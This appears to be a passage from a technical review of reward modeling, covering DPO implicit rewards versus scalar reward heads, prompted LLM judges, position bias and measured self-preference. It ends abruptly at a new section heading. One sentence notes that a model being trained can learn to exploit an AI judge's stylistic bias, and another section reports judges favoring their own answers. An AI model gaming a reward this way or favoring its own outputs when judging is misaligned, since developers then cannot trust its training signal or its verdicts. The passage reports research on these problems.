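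Across their 221 combinations, Xu and colleagues also report a strong correlation between the numerator model's lead over the denominator model on ArenaHard and how accurately the likelihood ratio ranked responses. When neither model was ahead, accuracy was about 50%. Part of this pattern may follow from arithmetic. Swapping the two models reverses the sign of every score, so a combination with 80% accuracy in one order has 20% in the other. The sample has 100 Llama and 121 Mistral combinations, which matches complete grids of ten and eleven models. If it includes both orders, half of the points mirror the other half, and the fitted line has to pass through 50% at a gap of zero. The correlation still shows that the ratio is usually more accurate with the better assistant in the numerator.

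The paper presents the method as a way to stop relying on human annotation, and it does save the developer from collecting new labels. It also produces useful training data. Llama 3 8B Instruct improved from 22.3% to 37.4% on ArenaHard after preference training on pairs that the ratio had labeled. But the paper recommends a numerator model with strong preference alignment and a denominator model with no preference training. The ratio then largely reflects preferences that the numerator model learned from earlier labels, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what a model knew before it saw any preference labels.

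### Two ways to rank with a DPO model

A DPO model can rank two responses by its own probabilities or by how much each probability changed from the reference model. Chen and colleagues call the first method's success rate "ranking accuracy" and the second's "reward accuracy". The two methods can disagree. To show this with the bread example, we invent log-probabilities for the model after DPO training and set $\beta=0.1$.

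| Response | Reference model | After DPO | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It just does." | −5.2 | −7.2 | −2.0 | −0.20 |
| "Yeast feeds on sugar and releases gas." | −8.0 | −7.6 | +0.4 | +0.04 |

The trained model still gives the empty answer a higher probability than the informative one, so ranking them by likelihood gives the wrong order. The implicit reward ranks them correctly because training lowered the empty answer's probability and raised the informative answer's. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward difference of 0.24 implies a 56% chance that a rater prefers the informative answer.

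RewardBench scores DPO models by the implicit reward, which is based on the ratio of the trained model's likelihood to the reference model's. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy, which uses only the trained model's likelihoods, more important in practice, because an assistant generates text from its own probabilities and not from the ratio. However, the ratio is more sensitive to what the labels changed. On the HH-RLHF test set, Zephyr 7B ranked 50.9% of pairs correctly by length-normalized likelihood after DPO and 49.5% before, a difference well within sampling error.

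### How strong a preference must be to reverse a ranking

Chen and colleagues derive what DPO would achieve under perfect conditions. Let $\alpha$ be the true proportion of raters who prefer $y_w$, and suppose that their preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. A perfectly optimized model $\pi^*$ then satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

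In log form, the trained model's log-ratio between the two responses is the reference model's log-ratio plus the raters' log-odds divided by $\beta$. If 75% of raters prefer the informative answer about bread, their log-odds are 1.10. With $\beta=0.1$, ideal training adds 11.0 to the reference model's log-ratio of −2.8, which raises it to 8.2 and reverses the ranking.

Other pairs are far out of reach. In one HH-RLHF example that Chen and colleagues print, a user has been asking about VPN services and says he will check a review site. The chosen reply gives about 150 words of further advice, and the rejected reply is "You're welcome." Their Pythia 2.8B reference model gives the short reply a log-probability 457.6 higher. With $\beta=0.1$, the ranking reverses only if

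$$\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}>0.1\times 457.6\approx 45.8$$

Those are odds of roughly $10^{20}$ to 1, which no survey of raters could establish. If 75% of raters preferred the long reply, ideal training would change the log-ratio from −457.6 to −446.6. The model would still rank the short reply first by a huge margin, but the implicit reward would rank the long reply first and match the raters' preference exactly. The original error mostly reflects the length of the replies, not their quality.

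A second theorem expresses the same obstacle in terms of the training loss. If the reference model favors the rejected response by a log-ratio of $c$, the trained model ranks the pair correctly exactly when its loss on that pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta=0.1$, this threshold is 0.47 for $c=5$ and 0.007 for $c=50$. For the VPN pair it is about $10^{-20}$. The average loss on that pair over three training runs was 3.05, up from 0.69 at the start of training. In at least one run, therefore, the implicit reward was higher for the rejected response.

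Chen and colleagues then checked how often rankings reverse in practice. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with DPO and followed 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings by the time the validation loss was lowest. The loss still fell, mostly because the implicit-reward margin grew on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Longer training corrected more rankings, but only well after the model had begun to overfit.

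They also estimate how accurate ideally trained models would be on AlpacaFarm, where four people judged each pair. For Zephyr 7B, the estimates range from 90% to 100% depending on $\beta$, while its measured accuracy after DPO is 42% by raw likelihood. These estimates are hard to reconcile with the formula. When all four raters agreed, the researchers set the odds at about 1,000 to 1, or log-odds of 6.9. At the largest value they tried, $\beta=10$, even unanimous agreement would shift the log-ratio by only 0.69. Ideal accuracy should then stay close to the reference model's 41.5%, unless about half of all pairs were nearly tied under the reference model. The count of reversed rankings is better evidence because it doesn't depend on these estimates.

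Higher ranking accuracy doesn't always mean better answers. Early in DPO training, ranking accuracy and the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's answers rose together. Once the model had moved far from the reference model, its ranking accuracy kept rising while its answers got worse.

### Scalar heads generalize better to new wording

Since RewardBench appeared, researchers have repeatedly found that implicit rewards generalize worse than scalar reward models. Lin, Seto and colleagues wrote a 2024 paper on this "limited generalization capability" of the DPO reward. The gap is surprising because both kinds of reward model can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss.

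Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, explain it by how each reward responds to a single training step. To keep the mathematics simple, they hold the network's internal vectors fixed and train only the last layer. Let $h_w$ and $h_l$ be the vectors for the chosen and rejected responses in a training pair, and $h$ the vector for some new response. One step changes the scalar reward of the new response by an amount proportional to

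$$\langle h,\;h_w-h_l\rangle$$

The new response gains reward if its vector points more toward the chosen response than toward the rejected one. These vectors tend to encode meaning, so two responses with similar meanings should both gain or both lose reward, even if they share no words.

For the implicit reward, the change also depends on which tokens the responses contain. Each comparison between a token $a$ of the new response and a token $b$ of the chosen one has a coefficient

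$$\rho=\mathbf{1}[a=b]-p_b(a)-p_a(b)+\sum_v p_a(v)\,p_b(v)$$

where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the model's next-token probabilities at the positions of $a$ and $b$. Suppose that the model expects "yes" with probability 0.3 and "certainly" with probability 0.2 at both positions, and spreads the rest over many rare words. If both responses contain "yes", the coefficient is about $1-0.3-0.3+0.13=0.53$. If the training response contains "yes" and the new one "certainly", it is about $-0.2-0.3+0.13=-0.37$. The two words mean the same, but they compete for the same probability, so making "yes" more likely makes "certainly" less likely. The implicit reward of the paraphrase can therefore fall when it should rise.

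A theorem covers the extreme case where every response is a single token and the internal vectors stay fixed. Training then never changes the last-layer weights for tokens absent from the training responses. The log-ratio between two such tokens stays the same as in the reference model, so their implicit rewards remain tied and accuracy stays at 50% however long training lasts. A scalar head can rank the same tokens correctly if the internal vectors separate them.

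Razin and colleagues tested the prediction on statements a model could agree or disagree with. They trained both kinds of reward model to favor agreement, using four phrases for agreement and four for disagreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes" and "My judgement: never". They then tested the models on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". Both scored 100% on the original phrases. On the paraphrases, the scalar heads again scored 100%, while the implicit rewards scored about 2%. A score this far below 50% means training had reversed the ranking of nearly every paraphrase, as competition between tokens would predict.

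The result was less extreme with ordinary preference data. The researchers trained six released instruct models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on either 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of math solutions. The table shows average accuracies on seven test sets, some of which are GPT-4.1 paraphrases or translations of the UltraFeedback test set.

| Training data | Test data | Scalar head | Implicit reward |
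|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench, math | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
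| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench, math | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench, code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

Each test set contains only 200 pairs, so individual figures have a margin of error of up to about 7 points, and the gap in French could be due to chance. Scalar heads' advantage on UltraFeedback itself is more reliable, since they scored higher in all 18 comparisons there (six models with three random seeds each). Both kinds of reward model ranked more than 99% of their training pairs correctly, so the gap comes from how well they generalize rather than from a failure to learn the training data.

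Implicit rewards did better than scalar heads when the subject changed completely, for example from chat to code. Razin and colleagues do not explain this result. The 73.7% on RewardBench math may partly reflect surface features, since the reference solutions may differ from the model-written wrong answers in style as well as correctness. The experiments give more support to the claim that scalar heads handle new wording better than to the claim that they are always better.

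### Other explanations for the gap

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can rank responses well even if the model rarely generates correct ones. For the implicit reward to score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one, the total probability of correct responses need not grow by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. Any positive $\delta$ gives perfect accuracy, so this factor can be close to 1. A model that starts out producing a correct answer once in a trillion attempts could therefore learn to rank answers perfectly and still almost never produce a correct one. The result counters a suggestion by some researchers that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the same model must also generate text. They had reasoned that training has to raise a correct answer's probability to raise its reward, and that producing correct answers is often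 harder than checking them.

An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, confirmed this. Such routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. After training on 1,000 examples, an implicit reward based on Pythia 1B distinguished valid from invalid routes with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, compared with 98.0% for a scalar head. The same model generated no valid routes.

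The two rewards also use different inputs. A scalar head uses only the vector at the end of the response, while the implicit reward sums contributions from every token and subtracts the reference model's log-probability. The researchers trained a scalar head on the average of all the response's vectors, and separately trained a likelihood-based reward without a reference model. The gap remained in both cases, so neither difference seems to explain it. They ran this check on one starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with one training set.

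### What the starting model already represented

The implicit reward subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities, so it excludes any ability to rank responses that those log-probabilities already showed. A base model with 73% likelihood accuracy and one with 50% both begin DPO with a reward of zero. High accuracy after training therefore doesn't measure how well the model could rank responses beforehand, although it may still depend on what the model learned in pretraining.

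Low accuracy is just as hard to interpret, as the experiment with agreeing and disagreeing phrases shows. Before training any reward model, Razin and colleagues took the language models' internal vectors for the eight original phrases and found the direction that best separated agreement from disagreement. This direction ranked all the paraphrases correctly in the instruct models and about 97% of them in the base models, Pythia 1B and Llama 3.2 1B. The labels indicated which side counted as better, but eight phrases could not have taught a model that "nope" means much the same as "never". The base models had learned this in pretraining, yet the implicit rewards trained from the same kind of model ranked almost every paraphrase the wrong way round. Agreement is a much simpler concept than the quality of an answer, so the result doesn't show that base models represent quality equally well.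 But it does show that we can't infer from a poor implicit reward that the starting model lacked the relevant distinction.

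## Asking the model which response is better

In the experiment on agreeing phrases, the base models represented a distinction that the implicit rewards trained from them got backwards. A more direct way to use what a model has learned is to put both responses into a prompt and ask which is better. The model's answer is called a prompted judgment. The model still only predicts the next token, but that token now gives its choice between the responses, so a rare word or a long sentence no longer automatically lowers a response's score.

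### Reading the verdict from the next token

A typical prompt contains the user's question, the two responses labeled A and B, and a last line such as "The answer is:". The model doesn't have to write anything. A program reads the probabilities of A and B as the next token and divides each by their sum:

$$P(\text{A is better})=\frac{\pi(\text{A}\mid\text{prompt})}{\pi(\text{A}\mid\text{prompt})+\pi(\text{B}\mid\text{prompt})}$$

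Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens "1" and "2". They chose this over a written verdict because a probability contains more information than a choice alone.

Many models favor the response in one of the two positions regardless of content, which is called position bias. The usual remedy is to run a second prompt with the responses swapped and average the results. Here are invented probabilities for the two answers to "Why does bread rise?", the uninformative "It just does." and the informative one about yeast.

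| Order | Token A | Token B | Share for the informative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty answer as A | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Informative answer as A | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.85 |

With the first order alone, the empty answer ranks higher. Averaged over both orders, the informative answer's share is 0.625, so it correctly ranks higher.

Averaging ranks the two responses by the model's real preference if position adds a constant to the log-odds. Let $d$ be the model's real preference for the informative answer and $b$ its preference for position A. The two shares are then $\sigma(d-b)$ and $\sigma(d+b)$, and their average is above one half whenever $d$ is positive, however large $b$ is. In the example, $d$ is 0.67 and $b$ is 1.07, so the average favors the informative answer even though position matters more than content. If the bias varies from pair to pair, swapping removes only part of it. Some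 commercial models return text without probabilities, so the researcher has to record a tie when the two verdicts conflict.

### Scoring one response at a time

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) distinguishes this pairwise judging from pointwise judging, in which the model rates each response separately, and listwise judging, in which it judges several responses at once. A pointwise judge sees only one response at a time, so response order can't bias it, and it gives each response a number, as a reward model does.

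The most likely grade is a crude score, because two responses often get the same one. Lee and colleagues used the expected grade instead:

$$s(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid x,y)$$

Suppose the model gives one response a grade of 7 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4, and gives another response the same grades with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The most likely grade is 7 for both, but the expected grades are 7.4 and 7.2.

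### Worked examples, criteria and reasoning

A base model may not answer a question it is given. After "The answer is:" it might continue with a blank line or another question, as a web page would. Researchers therefore show it a few finished judgments first, which is called few-shot prompting. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave their base models two examples, each with a query, two responses and the letter of the better one, while the instruct models got only instructions. These examples are themselves preference labels. Two labels can hardly teach a concept of quality, but they can show which kind of quality the researcher has in mind. If both have the answer A, they may also bias the model toward A.

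A prompt can also state a criterion. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 principles about harmlessness and picked one at random for each comparison. One principle begins "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" The criterion has the same role as the descriptions of good and bad assistants in a likelihood ratio.

Finally, the model can reason before it answers, which researchers call chain of thought. Lee and colleagues first had the model explain which summary was better, then added that explanation to the prompt and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as before. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) includes a longer prompt of this type. The prompt contains criteria such as accuracy and depth, an instruction not to favor a response for its position or length, and a request for a short explanation followed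 by a rating from 1 to 9 for each response.

When a model reasons before giving its verdict, it usually picks a winner in its explanation. The verdict token then only repeats that choice, so its probability is close to 0 or 1. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues trained on these probabilities and got better results when they limited them to between 40% and 60%. Without the limit, the trained assistant's responses became more extreme.

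### Yes-or-no questions to GPT-2 and T5

An early test of prompted judgment used models that predate chat assistants, so preference labels could not have helped them. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) showed a pretrained model a piece of text, asked whether it contained, for example, a threat, and compared the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No". They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two of T5, a Google model that learns by filling gaps in text. Unlike the original T5 release, the version they used had not been trained on specific tasks.

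GPT-2 generated the texts, and Perspective API, an automatic rater of toxic language, provided the labels. For each of six attributes, such as threats and profanity, the researchers took the 10,000 texts with the highest ratings and the 10,000 with the lowest. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance on any attribute. The largest, with 1.5 billion, averaged 72.7% accuracy, and the 11-billion-parameter T5 averaged 87.3%.

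So pretraining alone can teach a model a distinction that it can report when asked. But this task was easier than ranking two answers, because the texts came from the two ends of the scale and a threat is more specific than an unhelpful answer. The researchers also used 2,000 labeled examples to set the threshold for the probability of "Yes", which corrects any general bias toward "Yes" or "No". Swapping the order of the two answers provides a similar correction for a pairwise judge, without labels.

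### Pretrained judges and trained preference models

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues directly compared prompting a model to pick the better response with training one on preference data. Their test had 438 pairs of responses covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. About half were comparisons that Askell and colleagues wrote in 2021, on which models by then scored well over 90%. The other 217 were new, harder and mostly about subtle harms. In some of these, an evasive reply counted as worse than one that was harmless and helpful.

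The researchers compared pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters with preference models (Anthropic's name for reward models) trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The pretrained models chose the better response in each pair by answering a multiple-choice question. They improved with size but remained behind the preference models. Reasoning before answering helped the larger models considerably, and averaging over five samples of reasoning helped a little more. Based on the trend, the researchers expected models larger than 52 billion parameters to be competitive with preference models.

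Without chain of thought, the judge's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated. Of the answers to which it gave a probability of, say, 80%, about 80% were right. The likelihood ratio in DLMA was much less well calibrated.

Two details weaken the comparison as evidence about models trained without human labels. First, the researchers tested both pretrained models and a helpful assistant already trained on human helpfulness labels, and they chose the assistant to produce reasoned labels for training because it typically reasoned better. Some of the benefit of reasoning may therefore depend on preference training. Second, the crowdworkers' labels had probably trained the preference models to reward evasive replies, as the researchers acknowledge, while the new comparisons penalized evasion. A preference model could therefore score lower because it matched its training labels. The gap between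 the two kinds of judge might have been wider on pairs that the crowdworkers had labeled themselves.

### Agreement with human labels in RLAIF

Lee and colleagues measured agreement on ordinary preference data, using three to four thousand pairs for each of three tasks. The summary pairs came from OpenAI's Reddit project, and the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs came from HH-RLHF. The judges were three sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, which had been instruction-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning. They had been trained on less preference data than most released assistants, although HH-RLHF had been public for about a year and could have been in their training text.

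The table compares the largest judge, using its best prompt for each task, with reward models that the team made by training PaLM 2 XS, the smallest version, on human labels.

| Task | Prompted PaLM 2 L | Reward model from PaLM 2 XS |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 78.0% | 79.3% |
| Helpfulness | 69.1% | 76.0% |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 72.1% |

A large model without reinforcement learning predicted people's choices nearly as well as a small reward model on two of the three tasks. The summarization figure is somewhat inflated because the team tested the judge only on pairs where the human rater was very confident. The team also chose the best of about ten prompts using the same pairs on which it measured accuracy, which raises the figures a little.

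The result is very different when the models are the same size. Prompted PaLM 2 XS agreed with the summarization labels 62.7% of the time, almost 17 points less than the reward model trained from XS. Prompted PaLM 2 S, the middle size, reached 73.8%. So for a small model, either training on the labels added a lot of ability to rank responses, or the prompt left much of the model's existing ability unused.

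The HH-RLHF labels follow a pattern that the older base models' likelihood scores didn't capture. Mostly noisy labels could have explained those models' near-chance accuracy, but a prompted model scored around 70% on the same kind of pairs and a trained one up to 76%. PaLM 2 L was much stronger than GPT-2 or Llama 2 7B and had instruction tuning, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from asking in words.

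Reasoning made less difference here than in *Constitutional AI*. With a short instruction, it raised agreement by 1.2 to 1.4 points on each task. With a detailed instruction, it added 0.6 points on summarization and almost nothing on the other two. Worked examples helped only on harmlessness.

### Base and instruct versions of the same model

A cleaner way to test for label exposure is to ask a base model and its instruct version the same question about the same pairs. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) did this with Llama 3, whose instruct versions have had preference training. Each model rated one response at a time from 1 to 7, without reasoning, and the score was the expected rating. The table includes a trained reward model for comparison. HHH is the set Askell and colleagues wrote, and Chatbot Arena is a website where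 people vote between two chatbots' answers.

| Model | HHH | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 64.3% | 63.6% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 78.7% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 68.8% | 71.9% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, instruct | 89.1% | 84.0% | 77.8% |
| Mistral 7B reward model | 89.1% | 81.8% | 77.6% |

Every base model scores 11 to 22 points above chance on every set, and the instruct models score 9 to 20 points higher than the base models. The margins of error are about 9 points for HHH, 2.5 for RewardBench and 4 for Chatbot Arena, so most of these differences are real. The 70B instruct model matches a reward model a tenth of its size, so a developer with a strong assistant may not need a separate reward model for ranking. We can't learn much from this match about what pretraining provides, because the instruct model was also trained on preference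 labels.

The figures for base models are probably underestimates. The prompt was an instruction with no worked examples, and it ended with the words "I give the assistant a score of". An instruct model has been trained on requests like this, while a base model has to treat the prompt as a document to continue.

Adding a criterion helped the base models more than the instruct models. For HHH, Pitis and colleagues added a sentence for each category, such as one saying that the response should refuse to engage with harmful requests. The 70B base model rose from 68.8% to 78.3%, and its instruct version from 89.1% to 91.4%. On Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4 wrote a criterion for each pair, the same base model gained 8 points and the instruct model gained 1. Part of the instruct model's advantage when no criterion is given may come from already applying the one people usually have in mind.

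The team also built a dataset in which the better response depends only on the criterion. GPT-4 Turbo wrote two good responses to each prompt and two criteria, each of which a different response met better. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion is the use of nutritional facts and history, and the other is discussion of the economic effects on the food industry. Without a criterion, all the models scored about 50%, as intended. With one, the Llama 3 base models reached 67.9% and 72.6%, and the instruct models 85.0% and 92.5%. Base models can therefore use a written criterion to some extent, though matching an essay to a description of its contents is easier than deciding which of two essays is better argued.

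### Judges on newer benchmarks

On JudgeBench, a newer test for prompted judges, style gives the judge much less help. *RTLC* (2026) uses a version with 350 pairs of responses, all written by GPT-4o, in which the correct choice is based on outside verification rather than crowdworkers' opinions. The questions come from tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, so the judge mostly has to work out which answer is right. *RTLC* reports that a three-stage prompt improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy without any fine-tuning. The prompt has the model research the question, explain it as if teaching, and then criticize its own candidate judgments. If the same model does better with a different prompt, its accuracy with the first prompt understated what it could do.

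On RMGAP, yes-or-no verdicts came within about 3 points of the best trained reward model. The judges in both tests were released assistants. Many other judges have had even more exposure to preference labels, because developers fine-tune them specifically for judging. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) lists three common methods, all of which start from pairs with known verdicts. A prompted judge's high place on a current leaderboard is therefore no evidence that a model could rank responses before it saw preference labels.

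### How much the order matters

Lee and colleagues counted how often each PaLM 2 judge chose the same position after the two responses were swapped, and so picked a different response each time. PaLM 2 L did this on 18% of the summarization pairs, S on 21% and XS on 56%. In these cases, L chose the first position 94% of the time, while XS chose the second 99% of the time.

A rough calculation suggests that position bias accounts for much of XS's poor accuracy. It assumes that averaging the two orders does no better than a coin flip on pairs where the judge chose the same position both times. Those pairs would contribute 28 points of XS's 62.7% accuracy. The remaining 34.7 points would come from the other 44% of pairs, where the content decided the verdict, for an accuracy of 79% on those pairs. The same calculation gives 80% for S and 84% for L, so XS would be almost as accurate as S when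 the content decided the verdict.

| Judge | Same position in both orders | Overall accuracy | Estimated accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 56% | 62.7% | 79% |
| PaLM 2 S | 21% | 73.8% | 80% |
| PaLM 2 L | 18% | 78.0% | 84% |

The estimate for XS is probably too high. Averaging should correct some of the biased pairs, and if it got 60% of them right, the accuracy on the rest would be 66%. A strongly biased judge is also consistent only when the difference between two responses is obvious, so its consistent pairs are easier than average. Still, the overall accuracy of 62.7% understates how well XS could tell summaries apart when the format didn't interfere.

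Position bias has also appeared in larger models. When Chen, Wang and colleagues tested three proprietary models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, more than 45% of the verdicts changed with the order of the responses. They couldn't get probabilities from these models, so they counted all conflicting verdicts as ties.

Another remedy is to discard the conflicting pairs. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) did this, keeping 307 of 382 pairs for preference training. Discarding them makes the training data cleaner, but accuracy on the remaining pairs overstates how good the judge is because the difficult ones are gone. A stricter measure keeps every pair and counts it as correct only if the judge picks the right response in both orders. On this measure, a judge that always answers A scores 0%, compared with 50% on ordinary accuracy, and a judge that flips a coin each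 time scores 25%.

### Do models favor their own answers?

A model may also prefer a response because it wrote it. This self-preference is difficult to measure, because a good model's answers deserve to win often. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore compared each judge with a reference verdict, the average of three other models. Their score is the share of wins that a judge gives its own answers minus the share that the reference gives them:

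$$\text{excess}=w_{\text{judge}}-w_{\text{reference}}$$

The reference was a fair but imperfect substitute for people. On 100 pairs, it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time.

The judges with the largest excesses were small or had no training after pretraining. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Llama 3.1 8B had an excess of 25.6 points as a base model and 0.2 points in its instruct version. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had an excess of 41.7 points when its answers competed with those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, while the 14B version had an excess of 2.1 points. The researchers conclude that self-preference exists after pretraining, that further training doesn't necessarily make it worse, and that it shrinks as models get larger.

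But a judge that guesses would produce the same pattern. If a model's answers deserve to win a fraction $g$ of comparisons and it judges by flipping a coin, it gives itself half the wins, an excess of $0.5-g$. A model with half a billion parameters should very rarely write better answers than one with 70 billion. If it deserved to win 8% of the time, guessing would give an excess of 42 points, almost exactly the observed figure. Guessing would also give the base version of Llama 3.1 8B an excess whenever its opponent writes better answers. These large excesses may therefore reflect poor judging more than a preference for the model's own text.

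Cases where the fair share is close to one half are more informative, because guessing then produces almost no excess. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, gave its own answers 53.8% of the wins against Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, while the reference gave them 49.0%. The excess of about 5 points is plausibly self-preference, though with 500 pairs it could partly be chance. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct slightly underrated its own answers against the same opponent, giving them 52.3% of the wins compared with the reference's 54.5%.

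The excess fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the Llama 3.1 8B base model, and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B one, when another model rewrote all the responses in the same "attractive" style. After fine-tuning on identical data, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B had excesses of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for their official instruct versions. Both results suggest that judges respond to a familiar style, much as a likelihood score does. But if rewriting or shared training made the two sets of answers more equal in quality, we'd also expect these results from judges that were guessing.

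When a model's verdicts are used for training, a consistent bias does more damage than equally frequent random errors. Random errors partly average out over many pairs, but the assistant being trained can learn to exploit the judge's preference for one style. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that an AI judge's bias can distort the training objective.

### Sensitivity to wording

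Some small changes to a prompt affect accuracy much more than others. Schick and colleagues saw little difference when they replaced "Yes" and "No" with "true" and "false", but removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" sharply reduced accuracy for almost every model. The text and the attribute were unchanged, so the models must have needed those words as a cue to answer.

The description of the attribute mattered more for small models. When the researchers asked about "toxic language" without explaining the term, the smaller models fell to chance, while the larger ones still did reasonably well. A small model could therefore score at chance on toxicity even if it could identify "offensive, abusive or hateful language" when the question used those words.

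PaLM 2 L's agreement was fairly stable across ten prompts, ranging from 66.8% to 69.1% on helpfulness and from 69.2% to 72.1% on harmlessness. On summarization, though, adding eight worked examples lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. Lee and colleagues checked whether they had picked bad examples by trying ten different ones, one at a time, and none improved on the prompt without examples. They suggest that the model could already do the task and that the examples interfered.

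Averaging over different prompts is one remedy. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues found that using all 16 principles gave a more robust preference model than repeating one. Averaging over several samples of reasoning is less dependable. It helped slightly in their tests but lowered agreement in tests by Lee and colleagues.

### What a failed judgment means

A prompted model that ranks pairs at chance may not represent the difference between the responses, or it may represent the difference but fail to express it in the required form. Pitis and colleagues' experiment with a perverse criterion helps distinguish these two explanations. They told the models that the task was to find bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. A judge that follows this instruction should agree with the usual labels much less than half the time. The pairs below come from Preference Bench, which GPT-4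 wrote.

| Model | No criterion | "Rate poor responses higher" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 83.1% | 77.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 88.3% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 80.0% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, instruct | 91.6% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.4% | 30.9% |

Both base models still gave good responses high ratings when the prompt set the perverse criterion. They could tell the responses apart but ignored the instruction about how to rate them. If they had been tested only with this criterion, their results would have looked like total failure. The 8B instruct model also ignored the instruction, so instruction tuning doesn't guarantee that a judge uses the criterion it gets.

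Some failures are only in the format of the answer. The local models in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* often left out the braces that the rating format required, so the researchers dropped that requirement. *RTLC* counts any answer other than A or B as wrong, which lowers the measured accuracy of a judge that picks the right response but writes its answer another way. Reading token probabilities avoids this problem but can hide a related one. If A and B together have a probability of only 1%, the model was about to write something else, and the ratio between them may mean very little. Reporting their combined probability would show readers whether the model was following the instructions.

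The preference model trained on LLaMA 7B's harmlessness judgments had an accuracy of 35.6%, so far below 50% that noise alone would not explain it. The judgments must have followed some real feature of the responses that tended to favor the more harmful one. For example, a base model might pick the reply that sounds more cooperative, and so choose the one that helps with a harmful request.

Fine-tuning on labeled verdicts solves the format problem but doesn't show whether the model could already recognize better responses. In *Preference learning made easy* (2025), a Pythia 2.8B base model learned to answer A or B from labeled pairs and reached 68.8% on the evaluation data. The training taught it both the format and the raters' preferences, so we can't tell which it had lacked. A better control would use the same prompt, without fine-tuning, to ask the model an easy question, such as which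 response is longer or which is in French. If the model fails, it has a problem with the format. If it passes but still ranks quality at chance, either it can't distinguish quality or the word "better" doesn't prompt it to do so.

### Verdicts and likelihoods from the same model

When researchers have tried both methods on the same model and pairs, neither has been consistently better. The endogenous reward beat yes-or-no verdicts on RM-Bench but lost to them on RMGAP. DLMA's likelihood ratio beat prompted judgment from the same model only on pairs the model had written itself.

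Style may explain part of this. On RM-Bench, the verdicts held up better than the endogenous reward when the wrong response had the more elaborate style. Asking a model about quality seems to direct it somewhat away from surface features, which always affect a likelihood. Model size also matters, because a judge has to follow the prompt before its knowledge can affect the verdict, whereas any model can provide a likelihood.

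All these comparisons use models with at least some instruction tuning. For base models, the closest comparison is across two papers. On RewardBench, Qwen2.5 7B was 9 points more accurate by length-normalized likelihood than Llama 3 8B was by prompted rating. The models and the selection of pairs differ, so the gap may have little to do with the method. One could measure how much of it is due to the method by using likelihood to score Llama 3's base models on the pairs that Pitis and colleagues used, and repeating the ratings with a few worked examples in the prompt.

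## Finding preference judgments by consistency, without labels

A base model's judgment of which of two responses is better can change with the format of the question or the order of the responses. One remedy is to label many pairs together, choosing labels that are consistent with one another. Researchers measure this consistency using the model itself, so they need no preference labels in advance. The two main methods are Contrast-Consistent Search, from 2022, and Internal Coherence Maximization, from 2025.

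### Opposite answers to a statement and its negation

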